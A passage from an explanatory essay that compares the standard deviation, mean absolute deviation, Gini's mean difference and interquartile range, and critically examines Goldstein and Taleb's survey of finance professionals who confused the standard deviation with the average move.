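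Gorard's historical argument applies at least as well to the MAD. For a long time, the MAD's main attraction was that people could calculate it faster by hand, and the statistician Egon Pearson still gave this reason in 1945. David reports that as late as 1939 Fisher could see nothing else in its favour. Computers have made this advantage irrelevant, but Fisher's 1920 proof still holds for normal data.

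Gorard is right that researchers often only want to describe the data they have. In that case there is no population value to estimate, so efficiency is irrelevant and the better measure is the one that readers understand.

When a researcher expects roughly bell-shaped data but is unsure about the tails, the strongest argument for the MAD is that it protects against a large loss of accuracy in exchange for a small one. If the data turn out to be normal, the MAD needs 14 more observations per hundred to match the SD's accuracy. If they follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, it needs fewer than half as many observations as the SD. Gerstenberger and Vogel also prefer the MAD to the SD, but they recommend a third measure over both.

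### Gini's mean difference

Gini's mean difference is the average distance between two values, taken over all possible pairs:

$$G = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|x_i - x_j|$$

The five temperature changes form ten pairs. The distances within the pairs range from 2 to 43 degrees and add up to 192, so their average, Gini's mean difference, is 19.2 degrees. It is larger than the SD and the MAD because two values can lie on opposite sides of the middle. For normal data it is 1.13 times the SD. Its formula contains no mean or median, so there is no centre to choose.

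The measure is older than its name. In 1869 a German professor, W. Jordan, proposed estimating spread from the differences between observations. He thought this would be far more precise because there are far more pairs than observations. David reports that C. G. von Andrae, a privy counsellor in Copenhagen, wrote to the journal within weeks to object. The differences are not independent, because each observation appears in many of them, and the average of their squares is twice the variance. But in 1872 von Andrae showed that the average of the absolute differences has an efficiency of 97.8% for normal data. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini published his work on the measure in 1912, and learned of the earlier papers only after he had finished.

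Gini's mean difference is 97.8% as efficient as the SD for normal data, so it needs just over 102 observations to match the SD's 100. Gerstenberger and Vogel found that it is as efficient as the SD for uniform data, where the MAD does badly. It is more efficient than the SD for t distributions with up to 40 degrees of freedom, and its break-even share in Tukey's model is only 0.03%. The MAD is more efficient than Gini's mean difference only for t distributions with quite fat tails (eight degrees of freedom or fewer), and even at five the difference is modest (2.35 against 2.15, relative to the SD).

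This is because Gini's mean difference treats values near the centre much as the SD does and distant values much as the MAD does. Its influence function is smooth in the middle and grows linearly further out.

Gini's mean difference also has practical advantages. The sample version is unbiased for every distribution with a finite mean, so there is no debate about which divisor to use, and an exact formula gives its variance in samples of any size. Computing it doesn't require going through every pair of observations, because von Andrae found a shortcut that only requires sorting the data.

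But few people know the measure, and it measures something slightly different: the distance between two random days rather than the distance of a day from what one expected. To know how far a forecast based on the average will typically be off, one still needs the MAD. Gerstenberger and Vogel themselves think the SD is about as likely to be replaced by another measure as the decimal system is by another way of writing numbers.

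### When the tails are very fat

A single value that is far enough away can make Gini's mean difference arbitrarily large, and the same is true of the MAD. For heavy-tailed distributions, Gerstenberger and Vogel therefore point to other estimators that can be much more efficient than either of these or the standard deviation. Trimmed measures discard a fixed share of the most extreme values, and M-estimators can give distant values less weight. Quantile-based measures use only the values at certain positions in the sorted data. The simplest is the interquartile range, the distance between the points that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data.

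Moving a value in the top or bottom quarter of the data further out doesn't change the interquartile range. The precision of the interquartile range depends on how closely the data are packed around the two quartiles, not on the tails. For a power law with an exponent of 1.5, halving its typical error takes the usual four times as much data, while halving the MAD's takes eight times as much.

The interquartile range is estimated more accurately than the MAD only when the tails are very fat. At five degrees of freedom, its efficiency relative to the SD is 1.33, well below the MAD's 2.35. The MAD already reaches 94% of the efficiency of the best possible estimate for someone who knows the shape of the distribution, so another measure could improve on it only slightly. At three degrees of freedom, the MAD reaches 68% and the interquartile range 62%. At two, where the variance becomes infinite,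 the interquartile range reaches 70%, while the MAD's percentage falls towards zero as the sample grows.

For normal data, the interquartile range has an efficiency of only 0.37 relative to the SD, so it needs 272 observations to estimate spread as accurately as the SD does with 100. The median absolute deviation also needs 272. Gauss put the number at 249 in 1816, which David corrects to 272.

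## What can the standard deviation do that the mean absolute deviation cannot?

A measure of spread is often an input to a further calculation. An investor uses the spread of two shares to work out the spread of a portfolio that holds both, and a pollster uses the spread of individual answers to work out the margin of error of their average. The SD makes such calculations easy because variances follow a simple rule of addition, which MADs lack.

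### Adding independent quantities

Suppose two independent quantities deviate from their means by $a$ and $b$. Their sum deviates by $a + b$, and the square of that is $a^2 + 2ab + b^2$. Since the quantities are independent, any given $a$ occurs with positive and negative values of $b$ that cancel out, so the middle term is zero on average. That leaves the two variances:

$$\text{variance}(X+Y) = \text{variance}(X) + \text{variance}(Y), \qquad \text{SD}(X+Y) = \sqrt{\text{SD}(X)^2 + \text{SD}(Y)^2}$$

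SDs of 3 and 4 therefore combine to 5, like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. *Why squared error?* derives the rule as a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The rule holds for distributions of any shape with finite variance.

The absolute value $|a + b|$ has no such expansion, because its average depends on how often the two deviations have the same sign and how large they are when they do. The table shows three quantities that all have a MAD of 1. The first is a fair coin flip that pays +1 or −1, and the last is a bet that pays +100 once in 200 tries, −100 once in 200 tries, and otherwise nothing.

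| Quantity | MAD of one | MAD of the sum of two | SD of one | SD of the sum of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Normal | 1 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| Long shot | 1 | 1.99 | 10 | 14.1 |

When two independent risks with equal standard deviations and equal mean absolute deviations (MADs) are added together, the standard deviation of the total is always about 1.41 times that of either risk. The MAD of the total may be the same as that of either risk or almost twice as large, and the two original MADs aren't enough to tell which.

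A second coin adds nothing to the MAD. Two coins pay −2, 0, 0 or 2 with equal chance, so the average distance is 1, the same as for one coin. When the running total isn't zero, the next coin is equally likely to move it closer to zero or further away, so the average distance doesn't change. A total of zero always moves 1 away. The total is never zero after one coin, but it is zero half the time after two, so the third coin adds a half. MathWorld's *1-Dimensional Random Walk* gives the average distances for one to five coins as 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.875, while the variance is the number of coins.

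The variance has its own name because of the addition rule. Fisher (1918), in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, wanted to divide the variability of human height among its causes. If the heights of fathers and sons have a correlation of 0.5, the father's height accounts for a quarter of the variance in the sons' heights (0.5 squared). If the parents' heights are independent, the mother's accounts for another quarter, which leaves half for everything else. The corresponding SDs are 50%, 50% and 71% of the total SD, which add up to 171%. Fisher's method grew into the analysis of variance, which Charlesworth and Edwards (2018), in *A century of variance*, count among the most powerful and widely used techniques in statistics. Shares of variance are hard to picture, though. For example, knowing the father's height removes a quarter of the variance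 but makes the SD only 13% smaller.

Researchers also use this algebra to combine groups. The variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average, and The Math Doctors' *Standard Deviation and Its Rivals* points out that this identity has no counterpart for absolute values. If two equally large classes have average scores of 60 and 70 and an SD of 10 each, the class averages are 5 points from the overall average, so the overall variance is 100 + 25 = 125 and the SD is 11.2. A MAD of 8 in each class would not be enough to determine the overall MAD, which could be 8 (if every pupil scored exactly 8 points above or below the class average) or about 9 (if the scores were normally distributed within each class).

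Taleb objects that a simple transformation can make other measures additive too. He is right for normal variables, where squaring the MADs, adding them and taking the square root gives the MAD of the sum. But for two variables that follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom, each with a MAD of 1, this method gives 1.41 when the correct figure is 1.5. The MAD is 0.64 times the SD for one such variable and 0.68 times the SD for the sum of two, so the conversion factor changes with each variable added. Finding the right factor requires knowing the shape of the sum's distribution, and the calculation then already uses the SD.

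### Portfolios

Share prices tend to rise and fall together, so the middle term $2ab$ averages $2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$ instead of zero, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two returns. An investor who puts half their money into each of two shares with an SD of 20% gets a portfolio SD of 14.1% if the returns are uncorrelated, and 17.3% if their correlation is 0.5. The formula also shows how far diversification can reduce the SD. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, even a thousand such shares would not bring it below 14.1%.

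For 100 shares, 100 SDs and 4,950 correlations are enough to calculate the SD of any mix. The MAD has no such summary, so portfolio models based on it go back to the full list of returns for each mix, which a computer can do easily. The calculated SD is also only as accurate as the estimates used in the formula, and few investors have enough data to estimate 4,950 correlations well.

### From a day to a year

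If daily returns are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the variance over $T$ days is $T$ times the daily variance, so the SD is $\sqrt{T}$ times the daily SD. A share with a daily SD of 1% therefore has an annual volatility of about 15.9% over 252 trading days, ignoring compounding.

The square-root rule also works for the MAD if returns are normal. If they follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, Taleb's figures imply that the MAD over 100 days is 12.2 times the daily MAD, so multiplying by 10 gives a result 18% too low. This happens because the sum of many returns is closer to normal than a single return is, so its MAD is a larger fraction of its SD.

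Even for the SD, the shortcut of multiplying by the square root of time can fail when volatility changes. Suppose the daily SD is 2% during a ten-day turbulent spell and 1% for the rest of the year. Scaling up the 2% gives an annual SD of 32%, but adding the 252 daily variances and taking the square root gives 16.8%. Diebold, Hickman and colleagues show in *Converting 1-Day Volatility to h-Day Volatility* that scaling by the square root of time exaggerates how much long-horizon volatility fluctuates. The addition rule still holds here, and the error comes from assuming that every day will be as volatile as today.

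Banks have also scaled large losses by the square root of time, such as the loss that a portfolio exceeds on only one day in a hundred. The addition rule doesn't justify this, because it concerns variances, not the chance of an extreme loss. *On time-scaling of risk and the square–root–of–time rule* shows that the practice systematically understates risk when prices sometimes jump.

When the variance is infinite, the addition rule is true but useless. The MAD can still be scaled, at least for Mandelbrot's stable distributions, where the MAD of a sum of $n$ independent changes is $n^{1/\alpha}$ times the MAD of one. If $\alpha$ is 1.7, Mandelbrot's approximate figure for cotton prices, the MAD over 100 days is 15 times the daily MAD. A finite but badly estimated variance is a more common problem. If the estimate of the daily SD is 10% too low, the annual SD calculated from it will also be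 10% too low, even if the scaling is exact.

Taleb also argues that people who use the SD in equations often end up converting it back into the MAD, as in option pricing. An at-the-money straddle is a pair of options that together pay the distance between a share's future price and its price today, in either direction, so its fair price is an average absolute deviation. For a share at $100 with an annual volatility of 20% and no interest, the standard Black-Scholes formula gives about $16 for a one-year straddle, which is 0.8 times 20. But to price a three-month straddle, a trader first divides the variance by four, which halves the volatility, and only then converts the result to about $8. The calculation therefore uses both measures, with the SD adjusting for the shorter period and the MAD giving the price.

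### The standard error of a mean

The sum of $n$ independent values has a variance of $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the mean divides the variance by $n^2$, so the standard error of the mean is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n\sigma^2}}{n} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If half the voters support a candidate and we count support as 1 and opposition as 0, the SD of a single answer is 0.5. The share of supporters in a random sample of 1,000 voters then has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin of error is 3.1 points.

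Taleb asks how many observations from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom give as stable a mean as 30 normal observations, when the two distributions have the same MAD. Variances give a rough answer in one step. The t distribution's variance is 1.57 times the normal's, so it takes about 30 × 1.57 = 47 observations. Taleb measures the stability of the mean by its MAD and gets 120. His own figures for how the MAD of a sum grows imply about 45, so his approximation formula is badly off here.

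### Ten lottery tickets

Suppose nine lottery tickets are worth nothing and one is worth $10, but nobody knows which. What single value $V$ should we put on each ticket? For any $V$ between 0 and 10, the two criteria are

$$\text{total absolute error} = 9V + (10 - V) = 10 + 8V$$

$$\text{total squared error} = 9V^2 + (10 - V)^2 = 10V^2 - 20V + 100$$

The absolute error is smallest at $V = 0$, the median, and the squared error is smallest at $V = 1$, the mean. Valuing each of the ten tickets at the mean gives $10, the correct total for the box. If each is valued at the median, the total is $0, and it would still be $0 if the winning ticket were worth a million dollars.

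The data scientist John Mount replied to Taleb in *Use standard deviation (not mad about MAD)* on the Win-Vector Blog, using a similar example with a $5 prize. He argued that the SD matters because minimising squared error favours models that get totals and averages right. He accepted that the MAD "may be great for reporting" and agreed with Taleb that people should not choose a measure out of habit.

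Mount objects to choosing a value by minimising absolute error. His objection doesn't apply to someone who values the tickets at their mean of $1 and then reports the average distance from it, which is $1.80 (the SD is $3). Since Taleb recommends the MAD around the mean, he can accept Mount's argument and still report the MAD.

In a comment on *Why squared error?*, Mount made the same point and got the reply that absolute error is just as good at finding medians. That is true, but the sum of individual medians generally isn't the median of the total. An insurer that set aside the median claim for each customer would usually set aside nothing. The median is a better guess when errors cost money in proportion to their size and only the individual case matters. In 1823 Gauss, who admitted that squaring was arbitrary, raised the underlying question of whether one error of double size is as bad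 as two single errors, or worse. The statistician Stephen Portnoy quotes the passage in Significance's *The shock of the mean* (2018).

Judging forecasts of the mean by absolute error can produce absurd results. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared several forecasters. A statistician who knew how the data were generated forecast each day's true mean, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05, although the asset's long-run average was 1. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, but the statistician had the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. When the statistician forecast the median, the average absolute error fell to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that forecasters need to know in advance either the scoring rule or which figure to forecast.

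### The central limit theorem

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities with the same distribution and finite variance is approximately normal, even if the quantities themselves are not. For $n$ quantities with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum has a mean of $n\mu$ and an SD of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The SD is the only measure of spread the theorem requires.

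The total for 10,000 of the coins described above is approximately normal with an SD of 100. The total for 10,000 of the long shots is also approximately normal, but its SD is 1,000, even though a single coin and a single long shot have the same MAD. An insurer or casino that knew only the MAD of each bet could be wrong about its overall risk by a factor of ten.

Anyone who calculates a margin of error for a poll or a clinical trial relies on a limit theorem, so Taleb's exception for people who derive such theorems applies to them too.

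Taleb's warning that the central limit theorem takes effect slowly is more convincing. When n t variables with three degrees of freedom are added, the normal curve fits the middle of the sum's distribution first, while the tails stay fat. Taleb cites a result that the boundary between the middle and the tails moves out in proportion to $\sqrt{n \log n}$. The sum's SD grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so going from 100 to 10,000 terms moves the boundary only about 40% further out, measured in SDs of the sum. Beyond the boundary, the SD gives only loose limits on the share of values far from the mean, such as Chebyshev's inequality.

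### Smooth curves and fast computers

Squared error is also easier to minimise. Its graph is a smooth curve, so the minimum is where the slope is zero. For a single value $V$ this gives $\sum (x_i - V) = 0$, and the solution is the mean. Fitting a line with several unknowns gives several such equations, all linear. The graph of absolute error has a corner at every data point, so its minimum can't be found by solving equations like these.

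This mattered a lot before computers. Portnoy recounts that in 1760 Roger Boscovich fitted a line to five measurements of the length of a degree of latitude by minimising absolute errors, to find out whether the Earth bulges at the equator. Laplace also favoured absolute errors but had no method for problems with many unknowns, such as the orbits of comets and planets. Least squares could handle these problems, and Portnoy thinks it succeeded more because of this convenience and Gauss's reputation than because of any proof that it was better.

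The computational convenience of squared errors has largely disappeared. Linear programming, a standard technique for minimising costs under constraints, can also minimise absolute errors. In *The Gaussian Hare and the Laplacian Tortoise*, Portnoy and Koenker (1997) combined newer linear programming methods with a way of simplifying the data first. This made minimising absolute errors competitive in speed with least squares, even on massive data sets.

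Gorard (2013) likewise argues that absolute values are no longer an obstacle to calculation. He simulated 1,656 trials with 100 cases each and measured the treatment effect with both the traditional SD-based effect size and a version based on the MAD. The substantive findings were the same. That shows the MAD version works, but it also gives researchers who already use the SD little reason to switch.

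With the full set of returns, a computer can quickly find the MAD of any portfolio. But a reader who has only the published MADs of two funds can't work out the MAD of a portfolio that holds both, even with the correlation between their returns and a faster computer.

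## What happened when finance professionals were asked for a standard deviation?

The SD is a poor way to communicate risk if readers mistake it for something else, whatever its mathematical advantages. The main evidence that they do comes from a question Taleb and the psychologist Daniel Goldstein asked finance professionals and students. They published the results in the *Journal of Portfolio Management* in 2007.

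Decision Science News' *We don't quite know what we are talking about* (2007) gives the full question, which describes a stock with an average return of zero. Regardless of direction, the stock moves by 1% a day on average, and the average rise and the average fall are both 1%. Individual rises vary, with some at 0.6% and others at 1.45%. Respondents had to assume normally distributed returns and 256 trading days in a year, then give the standard deviation of the daily returns and of the yearly returns.

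Since the mean return is zero, the average move of 1% is the MAD. In a normal distribution the SD is 1.253 times the MAD, so the daily SD is about 1.25%. The square root of 256 is 16, so the yearly SD is 16 times as large, or about 20%.

### Three correct answers

Goldstein and Taleb put the question to 97 people at a professional seminar, 13 financial engineering students, and 16 professionals at a bank. All the students and bank professionals responded, as did 58 of the people at the seminar, for a total of 87 respondents.

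| | Daily SD | Yearly SD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.25% | 20% |
| Most common answer | 1% | 16% |
| Respondents who were right | 3 | 0 |
| Too low | 65 | 76 (probably 67) |
| Too high | 10 | 9 |
| Left blank | 9 | 11 |

The yearly counts come from a draft of the paper, and they can't all be right, because they add up to 96 instead of 87. Someone probably swapped two digits, since the total would be 87 if 67 answers were too low rather than 76.

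The daily counts do add up. Only 3% of respondents gave the right figure, and more than half answered 1%. Even if the 39 people at the seminar who did not respond had all known the answer, two-thirds of the 126 people who saw the question would still have got it wrong or left it blank. One seminar, one group of students and one bank are not a random sample of the finance industry, so we can't use the 3% to estimate how many professionals in general would get it right. But if most professionals knew the answer, only a very unusual sample would produce such a result.

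The yearly answers add less evidence of confusion than they seem to, because someone who answers 1% for the daily figure and 16% for the yearly one has made only one mistake and then scaled it correctly. These answers also show that many respondents knew the square-root rule. The three people with the right daily figure only had to multiply it by 16, yet none of them got the yearly figure right. They may have left it blank or scaled it wrongly, or their daily answers may have been lucky guesses.

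### Knowing the formula

Goldstein and Taleb also talked to respondents afterwards. Taleb reports that people could give the formula for the SD when asked, but rarely understood their mistake at once when someone pointed it out. Some were puzzled because they had not known the MAD existed.

This is some of the best evidence for real confusion, because a respondent who had merely been careless should have seen the problem quickly. But Taleb doesn't say how many people took part in these conversations or how many reacted in each way, and the people asking the questions already had a theory about the answers. Respondents may also have been slow to understand because, to see why 1% is wrong, they had to grasp a measure that some of them had never heard of and how it relates to one they had always used on its own.

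People can know a formula without knowing what its result means. Hicks, Dewey and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Multiple-Choice Questions Reveal Students' Incomplete Statistical Thinking about Variation*, tested about 440 biology students at a US university. They chose the mean absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation because most students would not have learned the mean absolute deviation by rote. When shown the formula, 62% of students correctly identified it as the average absolute deviation from the mean, but only 40% could correctly interpret a value of zero, which means that all the numbers in the set are equal.

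Of the students who had already taken a statistics course, 69% identified the formula, compared with 57% of the others, but the two groups did about equally well at interpreting it. Hicks and colleagues also interviewed five students, four of whom thought that a MAD of zero meant the numbers were evenly spaced around the mean. At least one of the four had let the positive and negative deviations cancel instead of taking their absolute values.

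These were first- and second-year students, not investment professionals, and nobody asked them about the SD. Still, the results make it plausible that Goldstein and Taleb's respondents could recite a formula without really understanding it. The results also count against the idea that the MAD is self-explanatory. If most people naturally thought in average deviations, more than 40% of the students should have known what an average deviation of zero means.

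### Other reasons to answer 1%

Taleb explains the answers as attribute substitution, in which people unknowingly answer an easier question in place of a hard one. On this view, respondents gave the average move instead of the SD without noticing the switch. But they could have arrived at 1% in other ways.

The professionals may simply have repeated a number from the question. The figure 1% appears four times in the description of the stock, and none of the other figures looks like an answer. The year also has 256 trading days, a perfect square, which makes the question look like an exercise in scaling. Someone who thought the yearly part was the real test could have copied the 1% without much thought and concentrated on the square root, which is 16. Traders also often divide yearly volatility by 16 to get daily volatility, so 1% a day and 16% a year are a familiar pair.

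Other respondents may have pictured a stock that rises or falls by exactly 1% every day. Such a stock has an SD of 1% a day and 16% a year, so the two most common answers would both be correct. The question's text rules this out by giving examples of 0.6% and 1.45% and by specifying a normal distribution. Respondents who missed these details, or ignored them to keep things simple, still understood what the SD means, although they were wrong about the stock.

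It is also possible that respondents understood the difference but didn't know the conversion factor of 1.253. The formula for the SD was of little use to them because they had no list of returns to square. Few people know the conversion factor, especially if they have never heard of the MAD.

Someone who knew that the SD is larger than the average move should have guessed something above 1%, and could have come fairly close. If moves are normally distributed, their average size lies between the median size, 0.67 SDs, and one SD, so an average of 1% means the SD is between 1% and 1.5%. Only 13 of the 87 respondents gave a figure of 1.25% or more. Some of the lower answers may have been sensible guesses such as 1.2%, but the majority answered 1%, which is possible only if all moves are the same size.

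So not knowing the conversion factor cannot fully explain the result, and confusion about the SD probably explains a good part of it. We can't tell how much, because Goldstein and Taleb had no control group. They could, for example, have asked some respondents for the median move. The correct answer, about 0.85%, is also hard to work out from the description. If most people had answered 1% to that question too, the mistake would have had little to do with the SD in particular.

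### Converting an average is not the same as using an SD

In the Edge essay, Taleb goes further than the survey when he writes about what people do "after being supplied with the standard deviation number". The survey gave respondents an average move and asked them for an SD, but it did not ask them to make any decisions.

If people believe that the two measures are the same, they will make the mistake in both directions. But people who can't convert one into the other may still use an SD perfectly well. For example, a risk manager who hears that a stock's daily returns are normal with an SD of 1.25% can work out how often the stock will move by more than 2.5%, which is enough to set a limit on the size of a position. The manager doesn't need to know that the average move is 1%.

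Taleb has other evidence closer to his claim. He and Goldstein collected press clippings in which journalists described the VIX, an index of the volatility that traders expect in the US stock market, as an average move. He says that the US Department of Commerce also defined volatility wrongly on its website. These writers did start from an SD, but Taleb picked the examples because they contained the mistake, and he doesn't say how many explanations got it right.

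Taleb's retellings also exaggerate the survey's results. He says that "almost all" respondents gave 1% as the daily figure, but at most 65 of the 87 can have done so, because only 65 answers were too low. He also says that the professionals underestimated the SD by 20 to 40% on average. An answer of 1% is 20% too low if returns are normal, as the question said they were. The 40% figure requires an SD of 1.7%, which Taleb considers realistic for actual markets but which would have been a wrong answer in the survey. In the Edge essay, he calls the confused people "data scientists (many with PhDs)", although the survey covered finance professionals and students.

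### Later research

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the survey, but researchers cite it as an established result. Duxbury and Summers (2017), in *On Perceptions of Financial Volatility in Price Sequences*, write that in the survey even people with a background in financial markets mistook the average absolute return for the SD. Their own experiments are the closest thing to a follow-up.

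Duxbury and Summers studied what people look at when they judge how volatile a share is. Investors usually see a graph of past prices rather than a table of returns, so the researchers drew 16 graphs of 24 prices each. All had an average price of 12, but they differed in features such as the number of peaks and troughs, the number of changes in direction and the average size of the step from one price to the next. The average step explained most of the differences in how volatile participants rated the graphs, and the SD played only a minor role.

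People seem to respond to an average of absolute changes rather than to squares, but the average step from one price to the next is not the MAD, so this supports Taleb less than it first appears to. For example, the sequences 10, 10, 14, 14 and 10, 14, 10, 14 contain the same prices. The mean is 12 and every price is 2 away from it, so the SD and the MAD of the prices are both 2 in each sequence. The average step, however, is 1.33 in the first sequence and 4 in the second. A person who finds the second sequence more volatile is responding to the order of the prices, which neither measure takes into account when applied to the prices themselves.

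Duxbury and Summers describe an older experiment that supports the same conclusion. Lathrop (1967) showed people groups of lines of different lengths and asked how variable the lengths were. The order of the lines affected the answers even when the mean and the SD stayed the same, and even when the instructions said to ignore the order.

In a second experiment, Duxbury and Summers used graphs without a regular pattern and found that irregularity was a separate part of what people mean by volatility. Participants in both experiments distinguished volatility from risk. Because they judged graphs, the results help explain how people see a price graph but can't show how they interpret a printed SD.

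Duxbury and Summers also review studies of decisions. Duclos (2015) showed people share price graphs with either a low or a high SD. The SD affected neither their forecasts nor how much they invested, but the direction of the last price move affected both. Ehm and colleagues (2014) had participants divide their money between a risk-free asset and a risky one, whose volatility and return varied between three groups. On average, the groups put 51.7%, 56.3% and 54.8% of their money into the risky asset, and the differences were not statistically significant. Yet the volatility of their portfolios was 11.5%, 6.4% and 15.9%, which implies that the most volatile risky asset was about two and a half times as volatile as the least volatile one.

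The participants in these two studies hardly seem to have responded to differences in volatility at all. If investors pay this little attention to volatility, Taleb's description of their behaviour may be wrong, because someone who acts as if the SD were the average deviation is still responding to the SD.

### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could easily improve the survey by randomly assigning finance professionals to different versions of the question, each designed to remove one possible reason for answering 1%.

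One version could leave out the average and instead state that the stock's moves over 100 days, ignoring direction, add up to 120 percentage points. People who take the SD for the average move would divide by 100 and answer 1.2%, while people who fall back on a familiar figure would say 1%. The correct answer is 1.5%. Nobody could copy 1.2% from the question, so if it were still the most common answer, that would be much stronger evidence of real confusion.

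Another version of the question would ask only whether the SD is larger than the average move, smaller or the same. Answering it doesn't require the conversion factor, so respondents who had only forgotten the factor would say "larger". Some respondents could also see a chart of the daily moves, which would make it hard to imagine that every move is exactly 1%. If many more people answered correctly with the chart than without it, the wrong answers without it probably came from misjudging how the stock moves, not from misunderstanding the SD.

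A test of Taleb's claim about behaviour has to give people an SD and have them use it. Suppose a contract pays $100 for each percentage point that a stock moves tomorrow, in either direction. Half the participants are told that the stock's daily SD is 1.25%, and the other half that its average daily move is 1%. Both groups know that returns are normal with a mean of zero. The two descriptions fit the same stock, so the contract is worth about $100 on average in both groups. Participants who treat the SD as the average move would value it at $125. Cautious people might bid less than the contract is worth, but caution should lower bids equally in both groups, so if the SD group bid about 25% more, that would be good evidence for Taleb's claim.

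Such an experiment needn't be large. If bids typically vary by about half their average, 63 people in each group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. That makes 126 participants, as many as Goldstein and Taleb approached for their survey.

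## Why would people take a standard deviation for an average deviation?

Goldstein and Taleb's survey suggests that many finance professionals confuse the SD with the average deviation, but it can't show why. Taleb blames a badly chosen name and a mental shortcut, and says that newspapers and government agencies make the same mistake. Statistics courses may also contribute, because some teach the SD as the average distance from the mean.

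### A name that hides the squaring

Karl Pearson introduced the term "standard deviation" in a lecture on 31 January 1893. According to MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (S)*, it was a convenient substitute for the cumbersome "root mean square error" and for two older terms, "mean error" and "error of mean square". Pearson initially wrote "standard divergence" in his manuscript notes from that year, according to Stigler's *Statistics and the Question of Standards* (1996).

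"Root mean square error" is a clumsy name, but it describes the whole calculation, which is squaring the errors, taking their mean and then taking the root. Pearson's term, "standard deviation", doesn't describe the calculation, so readers have to guess what makes a deviation "standard". Stigler points out that the word can mean either "usual" or "ideal". Someone who takes it as "usual" will think of a typical deviation, and the average is the most familiar kind of typical value. Statisticians also traditionally called the MAD the "mean deviation", which makes the two measures easier to confuse because their names differ by a single word.

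Taleb writes that the confusion started with Pearson's term, but at least one older name was more misleading. Gauss had called the SD the "mean error", as Yule notes in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, and Pearson equated the two terms in 1894. Anyone who took "mean error" literally would have thought of the average error, which is the mistake Taleb describes. If a name caused the confusion, it probably began decades before Pearson introduced his term in 1893.

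### An easier question

Taleb's other explanation is attribute substitution, a term he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. People can easily picture a few days and how far each was from the average, but squaring those distances has no everyday counterpart, so Taleb thinks the average deviation comes to mind first.

Knowing the formula may do little to prevent the confusion. Kahneman and Amos Tversky noted in *On the study of statistical intuitions* (1982) that most psychologists decide intuitively how large a sample they need, then use formal methods to test the results. Similarly, an analyst might calculate an SD correctly in a spreadsheet and then read it as an average move. This might explain why some survey respondents could recite the formula but still gave the wrong figure.

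However, attribute substitution only predicts that people will swap a hard question for an easier one, not which easier one they will pick. The MAD is easier than the SD, but the range, the distance between the lowest and highest values, is easier still. The 2007 question stated the average move, which made it the obvious substitute. Someone who reads an SD in a fund's brochure usually sees no such figure, so attribute substitution explains their mistake only if people naturally think of average deviations.

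### What students learn

Statistics teaching could explain why people take the SD for the average distance in particular. DocMcKee's *Variance and Standard Deviation*, a chapter of an online textbook, tells students to remember that the SD is "simply the average distance of the individual scores from the mean", which is the definition of the MAD. The online course and the medical data library quoted at the start contain the same mistake. A student who learns the SD this way can get it wrong without taking a mental short cut.

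Some researchers even treat a similar idea as a sign of progress. In a 2002 study by Meletiou-Mavrotheris and Lee, undergraduates took a course that emphasised variation and came to see the SD as a type of average deviation from the mean. delMas and Liu (2005), in *Exploring Students' Conceptions of the Standard Deviation*, cite this as a better understanding. That is reasonable, because the SD is the root mean square of the distances from the mean, which is a type of average. The description also works well enough for comparing two data sets of similar shape. It misleads readers who forget the words "a type of" and take an SD of 14 degrees to mean that days differ from the mean by 14 degrees on average.

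delMas and Liu studied what students have in mind when they think about the SD. They interviewed 12 students at a US university who had recently covered it in an introductory course. On a computer, the students moved the bars of a histogram to make the SD as large or as small as possible, while the program showed them the mean, the deviations and the SD. They then compared ten pairs of histograms and said whether the second had a larger SD than the first, a smaller one or the same.

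Most students relied on simple rules about how the bars looked. To make the SD small, they put the bars next to each other, or the tallest ones in the middle. To make it large, several first spaced the bars evenly across the whole scale, which doesn't give the largest SD. With single values at 0, 4 and 9, the SD is 3.7, and moving the 4 to 1 raises it to 4.0. The MAD rises too, from 3.1 to 3.8, so these students would also have been wrong about the average distance.

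By the end, nine of the 12 students got nine of the ten comparisons right, but almost everybody got one pair wrong. Eleven students thought a bell-shaped histogram had a smaller SD than a U-shaped one, although the bell covered a wider range and had the larger SD. They had learned that values bunched in the middle mean a small SD, and overlooked how wide the bell was. For example, a U-shaped set of values between 4 and 6 can't have an SD above 1, while a bell-shaped set between 0 and 9 can easily have an SD of 2.

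delMas and Liu can't tell us how many students would confuse the SD with the MAD, because arrangements that make one of them large or small usually do the same to the other. Many of the students' explanations mentioned the mean, usually to say that the bars were close to it or far away, but none of the 11 types of explanation in the study involved averaging the distances from it. Even after lessons on the SD and with the individual deviations on the screen, the students mostly thought about shapes and positions. The interviewer also coached them along the way, so they probably started with an even vaguer idea.

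Teaching is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the confusion. A student who only vaguely understands the SD may well remember a short verbal definition, and some courses teach a wrong one. To test this, a researcher could teach one group of students that the SD is the average distance from the mean and another that it gives extra weight to large distances, then later ask both groups to interpret an SD.

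### Newspapers and official documents

Besides the press clippings and the Commerce Department's definition, Taleb recalls Federal Reserve documents with the same error. He also claims that every time a newspaper has tried to explain market volatility, it has described the mean deviation in words but printed the SD, which is higher. But his essay doesn't name any article or document, so readers can't check the wording.

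Even if Taleb is right about all of these definitions, they result from the confusion at least as much as they cause it. A journalist who describes volatility as an average move must have got the idea from somewhere, perhaps a textbook or a trader. The article may pass the mistake on to thousands of readers, but that doesn't explain how the mistake arose.

### What people mean by "variance"

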